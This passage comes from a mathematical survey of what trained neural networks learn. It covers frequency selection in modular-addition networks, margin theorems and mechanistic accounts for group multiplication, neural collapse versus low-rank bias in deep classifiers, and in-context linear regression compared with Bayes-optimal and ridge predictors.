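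That cancellation is possible only if a and b have separate input weights. He and colleagues studied quadratic neurons that use the same weights for both inputs. Even with every frequency present and the shifts evenly spread, such a network has false peaks at 2a and 2b, half as high as the peak at the correct answer. If a = 3 and b = 5, the correct answer is 8, but 6 and 10 also get raised scores. The network still answers correctly, but its lead is half what it would be without the false peaks. Sharing the input weights changes the constraint set, so the theorem's margin is not the right target for this network.

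*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that clocks and pizzas are versions of one algorithm. In both, a neuron responds to numbers at roughly regular intervals. In one pizza network with p = 59, neurons with frequency 15 respond to numbers about four apart, because 59/15 ≈ 3.93. Groups of neurons with different intervals together pick out one answer, much as the Chinese remainder theorem identifies a number from its remainders after division by several others. The two methods match at this level of description but use different formulas for the scores, so whether trained networks agree depends partly on the level used.

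### How a neuron gets its frequency

The margin theorem describes the best finished network. Two other papers derive single-frequency neurons from the course of training, starting from small random weights.

He and colleagues show that the two approaches are connected. When the weights are small, all scores are close to zero, and the cross-entropy loss is nearly a constant minus the average lead over all answers. Lowering the loss therefore means raising almost the same average that Morwani and colleagues use in their upper bound. This gives a reason to expect single-frequency neurons early in training, long before the weights are large enough for the theorem about vanishing penalties to apply.

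At first, each neuron contains a mixture of all frequencies. He and colleagues found that with quadratic neurons these frequencies grow almost independently. Let α and β be the heights of the input and output waves at one frequency, and let D be their misalignment, which is twice the shift of the input wave minus the shift of the output wave. The growth rates are approximately

dα/dt = 2pαβ cos D

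dβ/dt = pα² cos D

while D moves towards zero. A frequency with large and well-aligned waves grows faster, and the larger it gets, the faster it grows. The winner soon dwarfs all the others in the neuron. If all frequencies start at the same height, He and colleagues prove that the one with the smallest misalignment wins with high probability.

The random starting weights thus determine each neuron's frequency. In a network of 512 ReLU neurons with p = 23, trained on all pairs, the neurons covered all 11 frequencies. Random assignment alone would almost certainly produce this result, because each frequency would get about 47 neurons on average. It would also almost certainly cover every frequency in the test by Morwani and colleagues. If 500 neurons were randomly assigned to 35 frequencies, the chance of missing at least one would be about 1 in 50,000.

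Full coverage in such wide networks is therefore weak evidence that training maximises the margin. The measured margin is better evidence, since reaching the maximum also requires the right balance between frequencies and the right shifts. A network with only slightly more neurons than the theorem requires would be a harder test of coverage, because some frequencies would probably start with too few neurons.

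However, random choice can't explain why the transformer uses only five frequencies. If each of its 512 neurons had a random, independent frequency, together they would have covered nearly all 56 possible frequencies. The neurons' frequencies are not independent, because all the neurons read from the same learned representation of the numbers. Weight decay may also remove frequencies that start out weak.

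*Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) explains the order in which a network learns its frequencies. They use quadratic neurons with separate weights for a and b, squared error and very small starting weights. In their approximation of training, all neurons start out dormant. A dormant neuron has almost no effect on the output, but its weights turn towards the direction most useful for reducing the remaining error. When its weights become large enough, the neuron activates and the loss drops. The neurons that are still dormant then start turning towards the direction most useful for reducing the error that is left. This can continue until no dormant neurons remain.

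The best direction for a dormant neuron is again three cosine waves of the same frequency, and the formula for its usefulness contains the same constant, √(2/27). The two papers derive the same neuron, one from the maximum margin and the other from the early growth of the weights under a different loss.

In this set-up, the input can represent each number by a shifted copy of any chosen pattern. The network learns the pattern's strongest frequency first. In one experiment with p = 20, the pattern contained three waves with strengths of 10, 5 and 2.5, and the network learned them in that order. The estimated wait before the network learns a wave is inversely proportional to the cube of the wave's strength, so halving the strength makes the wait about eight times as long if the neurons start at the same size.

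The other studies mostly use one-hot inputs, in which each number has its own input that is 1 when the number is present and 0 otherwise. With these inputs, all frequencies are equally strong, so this theory predicts no particular order, and differences in the starting weights must determine it.

Kunin and colleagues also prove that once neurons have aligned with a frequency, the gradient has no component towards any other frequency. If every neuron started aligned with the same frequency, the network would therefore never learn the others, even though using them would lower the loss.

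*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) objects that explanations based on Fourier analysis assume that waves are the right way to describe the weights. That waves can represent modular addition does not mean that training must produce them. The paper instead uses the statistics of the training data to derive which terms dominate the gradient, and therefore which frequencies grow. Its experiments include data with some wrong labels, a case the margin theorem does not cover.

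## Group multiplication and the choice of representations

The integers modulo p form a group under addition. A group is a set with a rule for combining any two elements into an element of the set. It has an identity element, which leaves any element it is combined with unchanged, and every element has an inverse. How a longer product is bracketed doesn't affect the result. In many groups, unlike modular addition, the order of the two inputs matters. Morwani and colleagues extended their margin theorem to some of these groups, and other researchers reverse-engineered networks trained on group multiplication.

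### The six orderings of three objects

The group S3 consists of the six ways to rearrange three objects. These are leaving them alone, swapping two of them (three ways), and moving all three round in a cycle (two ways). The product ab means doing b first and then a. Swapping the objects in places 1 and 2, and then those in places 2 and 3, sends object 1 to place 3, but doing the swaps in the opposite order sends it to place 2.

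A representation assigns a matrix to every element so that multiplying the matrices matches combining the elements. It is irreducible if one cannot split it into smaller independent blocks. S3 has three irreducible representations:

- The trivial one assigns the number 1 to everything.
- The sign representation assigns −1 to the swaps and 1 to the rest.
- The standard representation puts the objects at the corners of an equilateral triangle, and assigns to each element the 2 × 2 matrix of the rotation or reflection that moves the corners in the same way.

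The sum of a matrix's diagonal entries is its character:

| Representation | Leave alone | Each swap | Each cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| trivial | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| sign | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| standard | 2 | 0 | −1 |

The character is always largest for the neutral element, and the algorithms below depend on this.

Representations play the role that frequencies played in modular addition. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) point out in *A Toy Model of Universality* that each frequency is itself a representation, which turns every number into a rotation matrix whose entries are the cosine and sine waves. In S3, each of the four entries of the standard representation's matrix gives a list of six numbers, one per group element. The trivial and sign representations give one list each. These six lists are at right angles to each other, so any list of six weights can be written as a mixture of them in exactly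 one way. A neuron lies in one representation if all its weight lists, for the two inputs and the output, are mixtures of only that representation's lists.

### The group margin theorem

Morwani and colleagues use the same set-up as for modular addition, with quadratic neurons, the matched norm and training on the whole multiplication table. They consider finite groups whose irreducible representations can all be written with real numbers. For these groups, they prove that in every maximum-margin network, each neuron lies in a single non-trivial representation and every non-trivial representation appears in at least one neuron.

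The theorem has two requirements. Let d be the size of a representation's matrices and χ its character, and let all sums run over the non-trivial representations. The network must have at least 2 Σ d³ neurons, and every element g except the neutral one must satisfy

Σ d^1.5 χ(g) < 0

The largest normalised margin for a group with |G| elements is then

2 / (3√(3|G|) Σ d^2.5)

For S3, the required width is 2(1 + 8) = 18 neurons. The sum in the condition is −1 for a swap and 1 − 2.83 = −1.83 for a cycle, so the condition holds. The margin is 2/(3√18 × 6.66), or about 0.024.

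An optimal network gives each answer c a score that depends only on abc⁻¹, where c⁻¹ is the inverse of c. This product is the neutral element exactly when c is correct. Each representation contributes its character, multiplied by d:

| abc⁻¹ | Sign | 2 × standard | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| neutral (c is correct) | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| a swap | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| a cycle | 1 | −2 | −1 |

All five wrong answers have the same score, as they did for modular addition when every frequency was present. Without the standard representation, two wrong answers would score as high as the correct one.

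The condition on characters comes from the proof's upper bound, which again averages over the wrong answers. An equal average was enough for modular addition. In S3, it makes a sign neuron look √2 times as useful as a standard one, and the resulting bound of 0.031 is higher than any network can reach. Morwani and colleagues therefore choose weights that make every representation equally useful, which here are 0.15 for each swap and 0.27 for each cycle. These weights lower the bound to 0.024, which the network above attains. Each weight is proportional to the negative of the sum in the condition. If a sum were positive, its weight would be negative, and the weighted average could exceed the highest wrong score, so it would no longer give an upper bound on the margin.

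The condition holds for rearrangements of up to five objects. With five objects it only just holds, since the sum for a cycle of all five is −0.3. It fails with six objects, since the sum for a cycle of five of them is about +11.

When the condition fails, Morwani and colleagues look for a smaller set of representations, and a matching set of wrong answers, for which all weights are positive or zero. If such sets exist and satisfy some further inequalities, each neuron of an optimal network still lies in one representation, but only representations in the smaller set appear, and only the selected wrong answers tie for the highest score among wrong answers.

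The main experiment used S5, the group of all 120 rearrangements of five objects. Its six non-trivial representations have sizes 1, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6, so the theorem requires 1,190 neurons. The network had 2,000 quadratic neurons and was trained with a small penalty on the matched norm. The margin approached the predicted maximum of about 0.00013, and each neuron ended up using only one representation. Larger representations got more neurons, as in the network that the proof constructs. Smaller runs on S3 and S4 gave similar results.

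### Matrix multiplication or cosets

Chughtai and colleagues had trained networks on S5 before the theorem appeared. Their main network had 128 ReLU neurons and was trained with ordinary weight decay on only part of the multiplication table. They proposed that such a network looks up the matrices of a and b, multiplies them in its neurons, and scores each c by the character of abc⁻¹.

The input weights contained only two representations, the sign representation and the four-dimensional standard one. Of the 128 neurons, 7 belonged to the first, 119 to the second, and 2 were never active. The two characters explained 85 percent of the variance in the scores, and keeping only the part they explained lowered the test loss by 70 percent. Removing the part of the neurons' activity that corresponds to the matrix of ab in the standard representation raised the loss from almost zero to 7.55, which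 is worse than random guessing.

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) repeated the set-up and reached a different conclusion. A subgroup is a part of a group that is itself a group, and multiplying every element of a subgroup by one fixed element of the group gives a coset. In S3, the two elements that leave object 3 in place form a subgroup. Its cosets divide the six elements of S3 into three pairs, and both elements in a pair send object 3 to the same place.

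In the networks of Stander and colleagues, the input weights of almost every neuron took only a few distinct values, one for each coset of some subgroup. For example, a neuron might give the first input one of the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, depending on its coset, and do the same for the second input. The two values cancel if and only if the product sends a particular object to a particular place. Each neuron therefore provides evidence about one such fact, and together these facts identify the product. The researchers trained 128 networks on S5 and removed the neurons that did not fit this pattern. Accuracy stayed the same in 126 networks and fell by a percentage point or two in the others.

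They found no evidence that the networks multiply matrices, except in the sign representation, where the matrices are just 1 and −1. In their account, the scores resemble characters because the network in effect counts the cosets that ab and c share. When they replaced ReLU with the absolute value, the average loss fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. The coset account explains this improvement, because any non-zero sum shows that the product is outside the coset, but ReLU discards negative sums. The matrix account gives no reason to expect it.

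That argument is weaker than it looks. In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) made the same changes to a network they knew the coset account could not describe, and got results in the same direction.

### How the neurons combine

According to Wu and colleagues, both earlier accounts described single neurons correctly but left out how the neurons work together. Their account starts from a set of vectors that a representation's matrices permute. The three corners of the triangle form such a set for the standard representation of S3, as do five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions for S5.

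Each neuron corresponds to a pair of these vectors, b and b′, and all neurons in a circuit share one direction a. Given inputs x and y, the neuron takes two vectors from the set, the one that x moves to b and the one that y moves b′ to. It subtracts the second vector's position along a from the first's and applies ReLU. If the product xy moves b′ to b, the two vectors are the same and the difference is zero. The neuron is therefore active only when xy does not move b′ to b, and its output weights lower the scores of answers that would.

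Suppose the three corners have positions 1, 0 and −1 along a, and one neuron tests whether the product moves corner 1 to corner 2. If y moves 1 to 3 and x moves 3 to 2, both positions are −1 and the neuron outputs zero. If y moves 1 to 3 but x moves 1 to 2, the neuron outputs 1 − (−1) = 2, which correctly rules out answers that move 1 to 2. The neuron also outputs zero when the difference is negative, even though the product does not move 1 to 2, so a single neuron misses some cases. Together, the circuit's nine neurons, one for each pair of corners, always give the correct answer a score of 2. Two wrong answers get 0.5 and the other three get −1.

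This explains why both earlier descriptions of the neurons fit. The weights are mixtures of the entries of one representation, and they are constant on cosets because all inputs that move the same corner to b get the same weight. The calculation above requires that the neurons share the direction a and that every pair has a neuron, but neither property guarantees either condition.

The margin theorem also predicts the form of the neurons without determining the algorithm. Its proof shows that an optimal neuron depends on three vectors, p, q and r. The weights for the first input combine p and q, those for the second combine q and r, and the output weights combine p and r. The neurons that Wu and colleagues describe have exactly this form, with b, a and b′ as the three vectors. But the theorem allows many choices of vectors. The network in the proof uses the coordinate axes and computes the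 full character, whereas the trained networks use a permuted set and a shared direction.

### A test on one hundred networks

Wu and colleagues tested the accounts by turning each into a computer program that proves a minimum accuracy for a given network. The program for their own account builds an idealised network from the explanation. It then calculates how far the idealised network's score for the correct answer exceeds its scores for the others, and how much the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones. The real network must be right wherever the lead exceeds the possible difference. If an explanation captures the mechanism, its program should prove a high minimum accuracy and run faster than checking every input.

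They trained 100 networks on S5. All had essentially perfect accuracy, and in all of them each neuron lay in one representation and was constant on cosets. The program based on the coset account could not guarantee an accuracy above 0 percent for any network. The one based on the combined account guaranteed close to 100 percent for roughly half the networks and nothing for most of the others. This program took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.2 seconds for checking every input.

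A guarantee of zero doesn't refute an explanation, because the program's assumptions about whatever the explanation leaves open may be needlessly pessimistic. Wu and colleagues therefore inspected the networks with poor guarantees and found that 45 of the 100 did not fit their explanation. In some, the direction a varied from neuron to neuron. These networks had a higher loss and larger weights than those with a constant direction, which suggests that training had stopped at a poor local minimum. In others, some pairs of vectors had no neuron. The researchers speculate that these networks approximate the full sum, much as pizza networks approximate an integral.

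For the 55 networks that did fit, the average guarantee was 92 percent. A statement about individual neurons was true of all 100 networks, but the best available account of the algorithm covered only these 55.

### Which representations a network learns

The theorem predicts that all six non-trivial representations of S5 appear. In 50 runs that differed only in seed, Chughtai and colleagues most often found two of them, usually sign and standard. Some runs learned more, or different ones. No run learned the six-dimensional representation.

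These runs do not contradict the theorem, because they had a different constraint set and objective. They had far fewer neurons than the theorem requires, and these were ReLU neurons trained with ordinary weight decay on part of the table. The theorem can still show how much margin a network gives up by using fewer representations. For quadratic neurons and the matched norm, the same method of proof gives these values for S5, where "sign-standard" is the standard representation multiplied by the sign:

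| Representations used | Neurons in the construction | Largest margin, relative to using all six |
|---|---|---|
| all six | 1,190 | 1 |
| sign-standard | 128 | 0.83 |
| sign and standard | 130 | 0.78 |
| standard | 128 | 0.55 |

By this measure, the most common choice is worse than sign-standard alone. Chughtai and colleagues likewise report that sign-standard performs better than standard for a fixed weight size, but their networks learned it less often. Margin alone therefore doesn't explain which representations the networks learn.

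Wu and colleagues offer an explanation based on the number of neurons a complete circuit needs. The smallest permuted set has 5 vectors for the standard representation and 10 for sign-standard, so a complete circuit takes 25 neurons for the first and 100 for the second. They report that ranking the representations by the size of this set gives the same order as ranking by how often networks learn them. The smallest set for the six-dimensional representation has 20 vectors, so a complete circuit would take 400 neurons, more than three times as many as the main network of Chughtai and colleagues had.

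The order of learning may have a different cause. The sign representation consistently came first, appearing in the main run after about 250 passes through the data, compared with about 50,000 for the standard representation. Early in training, as in modular addition, the relevant measure is the correct answer's lead over the unweighted average of all answers. By that measure, the usefulness of a quadratic neuron in a d-dimensional representation is proportional to 1/√d, so a sign neuron is twice as useful as one in a four-dimensional representation. Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026) prove in *Sequential Group Composition* that two-layer networks with vanishingly small starting weights learn representations one at a time, in an order set by the input encoding, as with frequencies in modular addition.

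*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct result on the role of the seed. It studies quadratic neurons trained on the full table, in an approximation for small scores. For any finite group, it proves that each neuron settles on a single representation with probability one, and that its weights take the three-vector form of the margin theorem. In commutative groups, where the order of the inputs does not matter, the starting weights determine which representation a neuron learns, as in modular addition. All non-trivial representations are equally likely, so a narrow network can miss some, and the seed determines which.

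S5 is not commutative, and the analysis does not include weight decay, which could remove representations later. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, September 2026), a survey for mathematicians, lists the general case as an open problem, which is to determine the probability that a network learns each representation, given the group, the width and the strength of weight decay.

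## Class geometry in deep classifiers: neural collapse

The previous cases started from small artificial tasks, but research on neural collapse started from ordinary image classifiers. Researchers measured a regular structure in trained networks, then built toy models to explain it. That structure was the optimum in the first of these models. Researchers later found better solutions in models with more layers, but training often still ends in the original structure.

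### Equal angles between classes

An image classifier turns each image into a list of numbers, its features. The last layer multiplies these by a weight matrix to give every class a score. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, measured the features late in training, when the networks already classified almost all training images correctly. Further training still lowers the cross-entropy loss and rearranges the features.

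Suppose a network classifies images of cats, dogs and horses. Early in training, the features of each class form a loose cloud. Late in training, each cloud shrinks towards a single point, and the three points form an equilateral triangle, even if the feature space has hundreds of dimensions. The last layer has one weight vector per class, which points in the direction from the triangle's centre to that class's corner. In effect, the network then assigns each image to the class with the nearest corner.

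With C classes, the angle between any two class means approaches the widest angle that all pairs can have at once, whose cosine is −1/(C − 1). The means of four classes form a tetrahedron. For ten classes, the angle is about 96 degrees and the means form a simplex in nine dimensions.

Papyan and colleagues trained 480 networks with weight decay, using three architectures, seven datasets and up to 25 learning rates. They kept only the network with the best final test error for each of the 21 combinations of architecture and dataset, and these networks moved towards collapse. Because of this selection, the results do not measure how often trained networks move towards collapse.

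### Treating the features as free variables

To explain the pattern, Mixon, Parshall and Pi (2020), in *Neural collapse with unconstrained features*, proposed a model that leaves out almost the whole network. A large network can give its training images practically any features, so the model treats the features themselves as adjustable numbers and optimises them together with the last layer. In a simple version with weight decay, the objective is

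loss(WH) + (λ/2)(‖W‖² + ‖H‖²)

where W is the last weight matrix, each column of H holds the features of one training image, and λ is the strength of the penalty.

The images of a class should end up at one point. For a fixed W, the cross-entropy loss is a convex function of an image's features. Replacing the features of every cat image with their average therefore cannot raise the average loss, and it lowers the penalty unless the features were already equal.

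Proving that the angles are equal takes longer. In *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features*, Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2021) showed that with cross-entropy and weight decay, the simplex arrangements are the only global minima. Every other critical point is a saddle with a direction of downward curvature. As in the linear autoencoder, there are no bad local minima, so any method that can leave such saddles reaches collapse. They also found collapse in practical networks trained with several optimisers. Fixing the last layer as a simplex from the start and reducing the number of features to the number of classes cut one standard network's memory use by over 20 percent without making it less accurate on new images.

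At this stage, trained networks matched the theory's predictions. However, the model penalises the features directly, whereas weight decay in a real network penalises the weights that produce them.

### Several layers with a penalty

Researchers also found signs of collapse in earlier layers. *Deep Neural Collapse Is Provably Optimal for the Deep Unconstrained Features Model* (Súkeník, Mondelli and Lampert, 2023) extends the model to cover these layers. It keeps the features free but follows them with several weight matrices, separated by ReLU, and penalises each matrix. It uses squared error and no biases. In this version, the collapsed class means are at right angles to each other, so K classes take up K dimensions in every layer.

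They proved that for two classes the optimum is collapsed at any depth. When they trained the model, its loss matched the calculated minimum. They wrote that the theorem "explains the existing experimental evidence", although it covers two classes and standard image datasets such as MNIST and CIFAR-10 have ten.

A year later, Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2024) reversed their earlier conclusion for more classes. *Neural Collapse versus Low-Rank Bias* constructs a solution with a lower objective than deep collapse whenever there are at least six classes and four weight matrices, or at least ten classes and three weight matrices.

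The reason is the way the penalty adds up over a product of matrices. A matrix stretches space by certain factors along certain perpendicular directions. These factors are its singular values, and the number of non-zero ones is its rank. To produce a singular value s with a product of m matrices, it is cheapest for each matrix to stretch by the m-th root of s. The squared weights then add up to

m × s^(2/m)

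As m grows, s^(2/m) approaches 1 for any non-zero s. The penalty, apart from the factor m, therefore approaches the number of non-zero singular values.

A product of weight matrices with ten singular values of 1 has the same sum of squared singular values, 10, as a product with five of √2. With a single matrix, their weight-decay penalties are equal. The second product's penalty is 29 percent lower with two matrices and 41 percent lower with four, and it approaches half the first product's penalty as the number of matrices grows. Weight decay in deep models thus favours a few strong directions over many weak ones, which is a low-rank bias. Deep collapse uses one direction for every class, so its penalty becomes high compared with that of lower-rank solutions.

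### Ten classes from five directions

A low-rank solution still has to tell the classes apart. For ten classes, Súkeník and colleagues use only five directions in the middle layers, labelled A to E. Five directions form exactly ten pairs, so each class gets its own pair. Class AB, for example, activates directions A and B.

The last hidden layer has a neuron for each pair. The neuron for AB gives A and B a weight of −1 and C, D and E a weight of +1. Its input is −2 for class AB, zero for classes that share one letter with it, such as AC, and +2 for CD, CE and DE. ReLU sets the −2 to zero, so the neuron responds only to the three classes that share no letter with AB. Each class activates its own set of three neurons. This raises the rank from five to ten, so the final weight matrix can give each class exactly the right output.

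When the penalty is weak, both solutions fit the data almost perfectly, and the size of the weights decides between them. With one example per class and equal penalties everywhere, we can calculate the total squared size of the features and weights that each solution needs for a perfect fit:

| Weight matrices | Collapsed solution, rank 10 | Five-direction solution |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 31.9 |
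| 3 | 40 | 36.9 |
| 4 | 50 | 40.8 |

Collapse has a lower loss than the alternative solution when the model has two weight matrices, but a higher loss when it has three or four. The gap widens with the number of classes because the alternative represents each class as a pair of objects, and 100 objects form 4,950 pairs.

The five-direction solution shows that deep collapse is not optimal, but Súkeník and colleagues do not claim that their construction is optimal either. With six and with 15 classes, training found similar solutions with slightly lower loss than the construction. In a run with 15 classes and seven weight matrices, the early layers had rank three, half the construction's rank. Súkeník and colleagues also found low-rank solutions with four weight matrices and as few as three classes, which their proof does not cover. Nobody has derived the minimum for the general case.

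Súkeník and colleagues proved that one part of neural collapse still holds at the optimum, where all examples of a class have identical features in the last layer. Zangrando, Deidda and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Emergence of Deep Neural Collapse and Low-Rank Bias*, showed that this kind of collapse limits the rank of the weight matrices. At a critical point with weight decay, each weight matrix is proportional to the gradient of the loss on the data. A single example contributes a gradient of rank one. If the examples of each class coincide at some layer, each class also contributes only rank one to the gradients of later layers, so the weight matrices of those layers have rank at most the number of classes. Zangrando and colleagues also proved, under certain constraints, that from almost every network that fits the data there is a path of decreasing loss to one whose classes have collapsed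 to points, though gradient descent need not follow that path.

### Which solution training finds

In ten runs of the model with ten classes and four weight matrices, Súkeník and colleagues always got middle layers with ranks between five and eight. The final loss was lower than collapse's and close to the construction's, and a few runs reached the construction's geometry exactly.

Changing the settings changed the outcome:

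| Setting | Towards low rank | Towards collapse |
|---|---|---|
| weight decay | strong | weak |
| learning rate | high | low |
| width | narrow | wide |

Wide networks therefore ended with a higher loss than narrow ones, even though a wide network can represent everything that a narrow one can.

They then attached a few plain layers to a standard image network, ResNet20, and trained the whole network on real images. With ordinary weight decay on all weights, one of the middle layers had a rank of eight or nine on CIFAR-10 and between five and seven on MNIST, a simpler dataset of handwritten digits. In one MNIST run, the network reached the five-object construction. The learning rate no longer had a clear effect in this set-up. These runs used strong weight decay, 0.08 for CIFAR-10 and 0.04 for MNIST, whereas Papyan and colleagues had used 0.0005 on the same datasets, with a different loss.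 The low-rank results are compatible with the earlier measurements because weak weight decay often leads to collapse in the toy model too.

Before this work, trained networks seemed to collapse because collapse minimises the objective. Researchers had proved that it does so for simpler models with two classes, with a single weight matrix after the features, or, under squared error, with several layers but no ReLU. They had no proof for deep models with both ReLU and many classes, but the observed collapse of trained networks seemed to make up for that. The discovery of a better solution than collapse ruled out this explanation for those models, though the measurements still stand. Súkeník and colleagues concluded that when training a deep model ends in collapse, the cause is a bias of the training method.

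### Why collapse persists

Garrod and Keating (2024), in *The Persistence of Neural Collapse Despite Low-Rank Bias*, looked for the source of that preference. They mainly studied a deep model with cross-entropy loss and no ReLU, where collapse again means a simplex, and proved that collapse is not optimal with two weight matrices and at least six classes, or with three or more matrices and at least four classes.

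The alternative solution puts the classes in opposite pairs and gives each pair its own dimension, like the antipodal pairs among the feature polytopes. In deeper networks, solutions of even lower rank do better. Two dimensions are enough for any number of classes, because when the class vectors are spaced around a circle, each one overlaps most with itself.

For ten classes, we can calculate how much total squared weight each arrangement needs to give every correct answer a lead of 1, counting the features as weights:

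| Weight matrices | Simplex, rank 9 | Opposite pairs, rank 5 | Circle, rank 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 20 | 105 |
| 2 | 27 | 24 | 53 |
| 3 | 36 | 28 | 41 |
| 5 | 54 | 38 | 36 |
| 10 | 99 | 62 | 40 |

With few matrices, the circle is the worst choice because neighbouring classes are only 36 degrees apart, so the weights must be large to separate their scores. With more matrices, the number of directions matters more than the size of each.

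Garrod and Keating give two reasons why training may still end in collapse. The first is local stability. When weight decay is weak, the loss around some collapsed solutions does not curve downwards in any direction. Each of these solutions is either a local minimum or a very flat saddle, and gradient descent has trouble leaving both. Collapse is one of several places where training can get stuck in the deep model, whereas it was the only one in the model with a single weight matrix.

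The second reason is the number of ways to build each solution. In every hidden layer, the network can rotate the directions it uses without changing its output, if the neighbouring layers rotate to match. A wider layer allows more of these rotations, especially for a solution that uses more directions. As the width grows, the ratio between the dimensions of the two sets of solutions rises towards (K − 1)/r, where r is the rank of the alternative. For ten classes arranged in opposite pairs, the limit is 9/5.

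In Garrod and Keating's experiments, with ten runs per setting, collapse was unlikely in narrow networks and became more likely as width increased. It also tended to be more common with weaker weight decay. These results fit the argument that training reaches a larger set of solutions more often, but that does not have to be true, and Garrod and Keating call the explanation heuristic. They still observed low-rank solutions at widths where the collapsed set was larger.

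### Training without weight decay

*The Implicit Bias of Depth* (Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis, 2026) follows the course of training and explains the effect of width more directly. It removes the penalty, so the weights grow without limit, as in modular addition, and training tends towards critical points of the margin problem in the last table. Collapse is a local optimum of that problem but, with enough layers and classes, not the global one. Depth can therefore make collapse suboptimal even without a penalty. The paper proves that, for very deep models, the best arrangement within a broad symmetric family places the classes evenly around a circle. The deep networks that ended training with rank two had this arrangement.

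They also derived how the singular values of the score matrix grow from a special starting point. With L weight matrices and small scores, a singular value a grows approximately as

da/dt = a^(2L/(L+1))

With one weight matrix, the exponent is 1 and all singular values grow at the same relative rate. A smaller correction brings them closer together, which leads to collapse. With three matrices, the exponent is 1.5. A singular value four times as large as another grows twice as fast relative to its size, so early differences widen and the network moves towards low rank.

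Greater width counteracts this by keeping the early differences small. Garrod and colleagues proved that when the starting weights are random and the layers are very wide, the first change in the scores is proportional to a simplex, because the random variations average out. All relevant singular values therefore start growing at almost the same rate. By the time the differences could matter, the scores are large enough for collapse to be stable.

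The experiments testing this used ResNet-20 with additional plain ReLU layers at the end, with five runs per setting. On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, the rank fell as layers were added and generally rose with width. Across 45 MNIST networks, those with lower rank tended to do worse on new images, so the solution that better optimizes the training objective may be less useful.

### What skip connections change

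Garrod and colleagues point out that most of the networks in the original measurements had skip (residual) connections, which add a layer's input to its output. VGG, the only architecture without them, showed the weakest collapse.

Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2025), in *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers*, proved that global optima can again be close to collapse when networks have skip connections. They analysed whole networks with real inputs and weight decay, in which a normalisation step fixes the length of the features. If each block has a single weight matrix besides its skip connection, every global optimum comes closer to collapse as the number of blocks grows.

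In a network without skip connections, each layer needs weights to pass on every direction, and the penalty grows with the number of directions. A skip connection passes the directions on without using weights, so the weights only have to produce changes. Suppose a network with L blocks has to multiply a number by e, about 2.72. If each block adds 1/L of its input, the network multiplies the number by (1 + 1/L)^L, which approaches e as L grows. The squared weights add up to L × (1/L)² = 1/L, or 0.01 for 100 blocks. In a very deep network, the penalty for moving the features into place is therefore almost zero. Only the last layer's penalty remains, and the problem reduces to the original model with one weight matrix, for which collapse is optimal.

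Súkeník and colleagues trained such networks with 2 to 34 blocks, using five seeds per setting. Collapse became more pronounced with depth. Training on text was sometimes unstable, so for text they report only the runs that converged.

The argument is weaker for the many practical residual networks that have two weight matrices per block. For a block to add 1/L of the input, each matrix needs a weight of about 1/√L, so the squared weights add up to 2 over all L blocks, however deep the network is. For this design, Súkeník and colleagues proved that the optimum approaches collapse only if weight decay in all layers but the last becomes weaker as depth increases. They also give a dataset for which the optimum does not approach collapse under constant weight decay. How far the optimum departs from collapse on other data in that case is an open problem.

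## In-context regression: transformers that depart from the Bayes-optimal predictor

Researchers know the exact optimum for in-context regression and can write it as one formula, unlike for deep classifiers in general. Transformers reach this optimum in some versions of the task, but in others their predictions end up close to those of a different formula with a higher training loss.

In-context learning means picking up a task from examples in the input, without changing any weights. A language model does this when it continues a pattern from its prompt. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, reduced it to linear regression. Each sequence contains pairs (x, y) that follow one hidden rule:

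y = w·x + noise

Here x is a list of D random numbers, w is a list of D weights that defines the rule, and the noise has variance σ². After each pair, the transformer receives a new x and predicts its y. Training minimises the average squared error.

Before training, the researchers create a pool of M rules by drawing each rule's D weights from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve). Every training sequence uses a rule from this pool with new inputs and noise, so no sequence repeats even though the same M rules are reused throughout training.

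### The pool-based predictor and ridge regression

Under squared error, the best prediction is the average of the possible outputs, weighted by how probable each is given the examples. Statisticians call it Bayes-optimal. By Bayes' theorem, a rule's probability given the examples is proportional to its probability beforehand times the probability of the examples under that rule. With Gaussian noise, the second factor is proportional to

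exp(−Σ(yⱼ − w·xⱼ)² / 2σ²)

All rules in the pool are equally likely beforehand, so this expression is each rule's weight in the average. That average is the pool-based predictor, and no other function has a lower expected loss on the training distribution.

If the hidden rule can be anything from the full Gaussian distribution, its probability beforehand adds a factor of exp(−‖w‖²/2). The average rule is then the w that minimises

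Σ(yⱼ − w·xⱼ)² + σ²‖w‖²

This is ridge regression, an ordinary linear fit with a penalty on large weights. It doesn't refer to the pool.

Suppose the input is a single number, the noise variance is 0.25, and the pool contains two rules, with slopes 1 and −1. The first example is x = 1, y = 0.5. The squared errors of the two rules are 0.25 and 2.25, which gives them weights of 98.2 and 1.8 percent, so the pool-based slope is 0.96. The ridge slope is xy/(x² + σ²) = 0.5/1.25 = 0.4. After four identical examples, the pool-based slope is 1.00 and the ridge slope is 0.47. A slope near 0.5 fits the data best, but the pool contains no such rule, so more examples only shift the pool-based predictor's weight further toward the slope 1.

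Averaged over the noise, the squared error in the estimated slope after one example at x = 1 is:

| Predictor | Hidden rule from the pool | Hidden rule from the Gaussian |
|---|---|---|
| pool-based | 0.07 | 0.43 |
| ridge | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Ridge does equally well in both columns because the slopes 1 and −1 have the same mean and variance as the Gaussian.

### The task-diversity threshold

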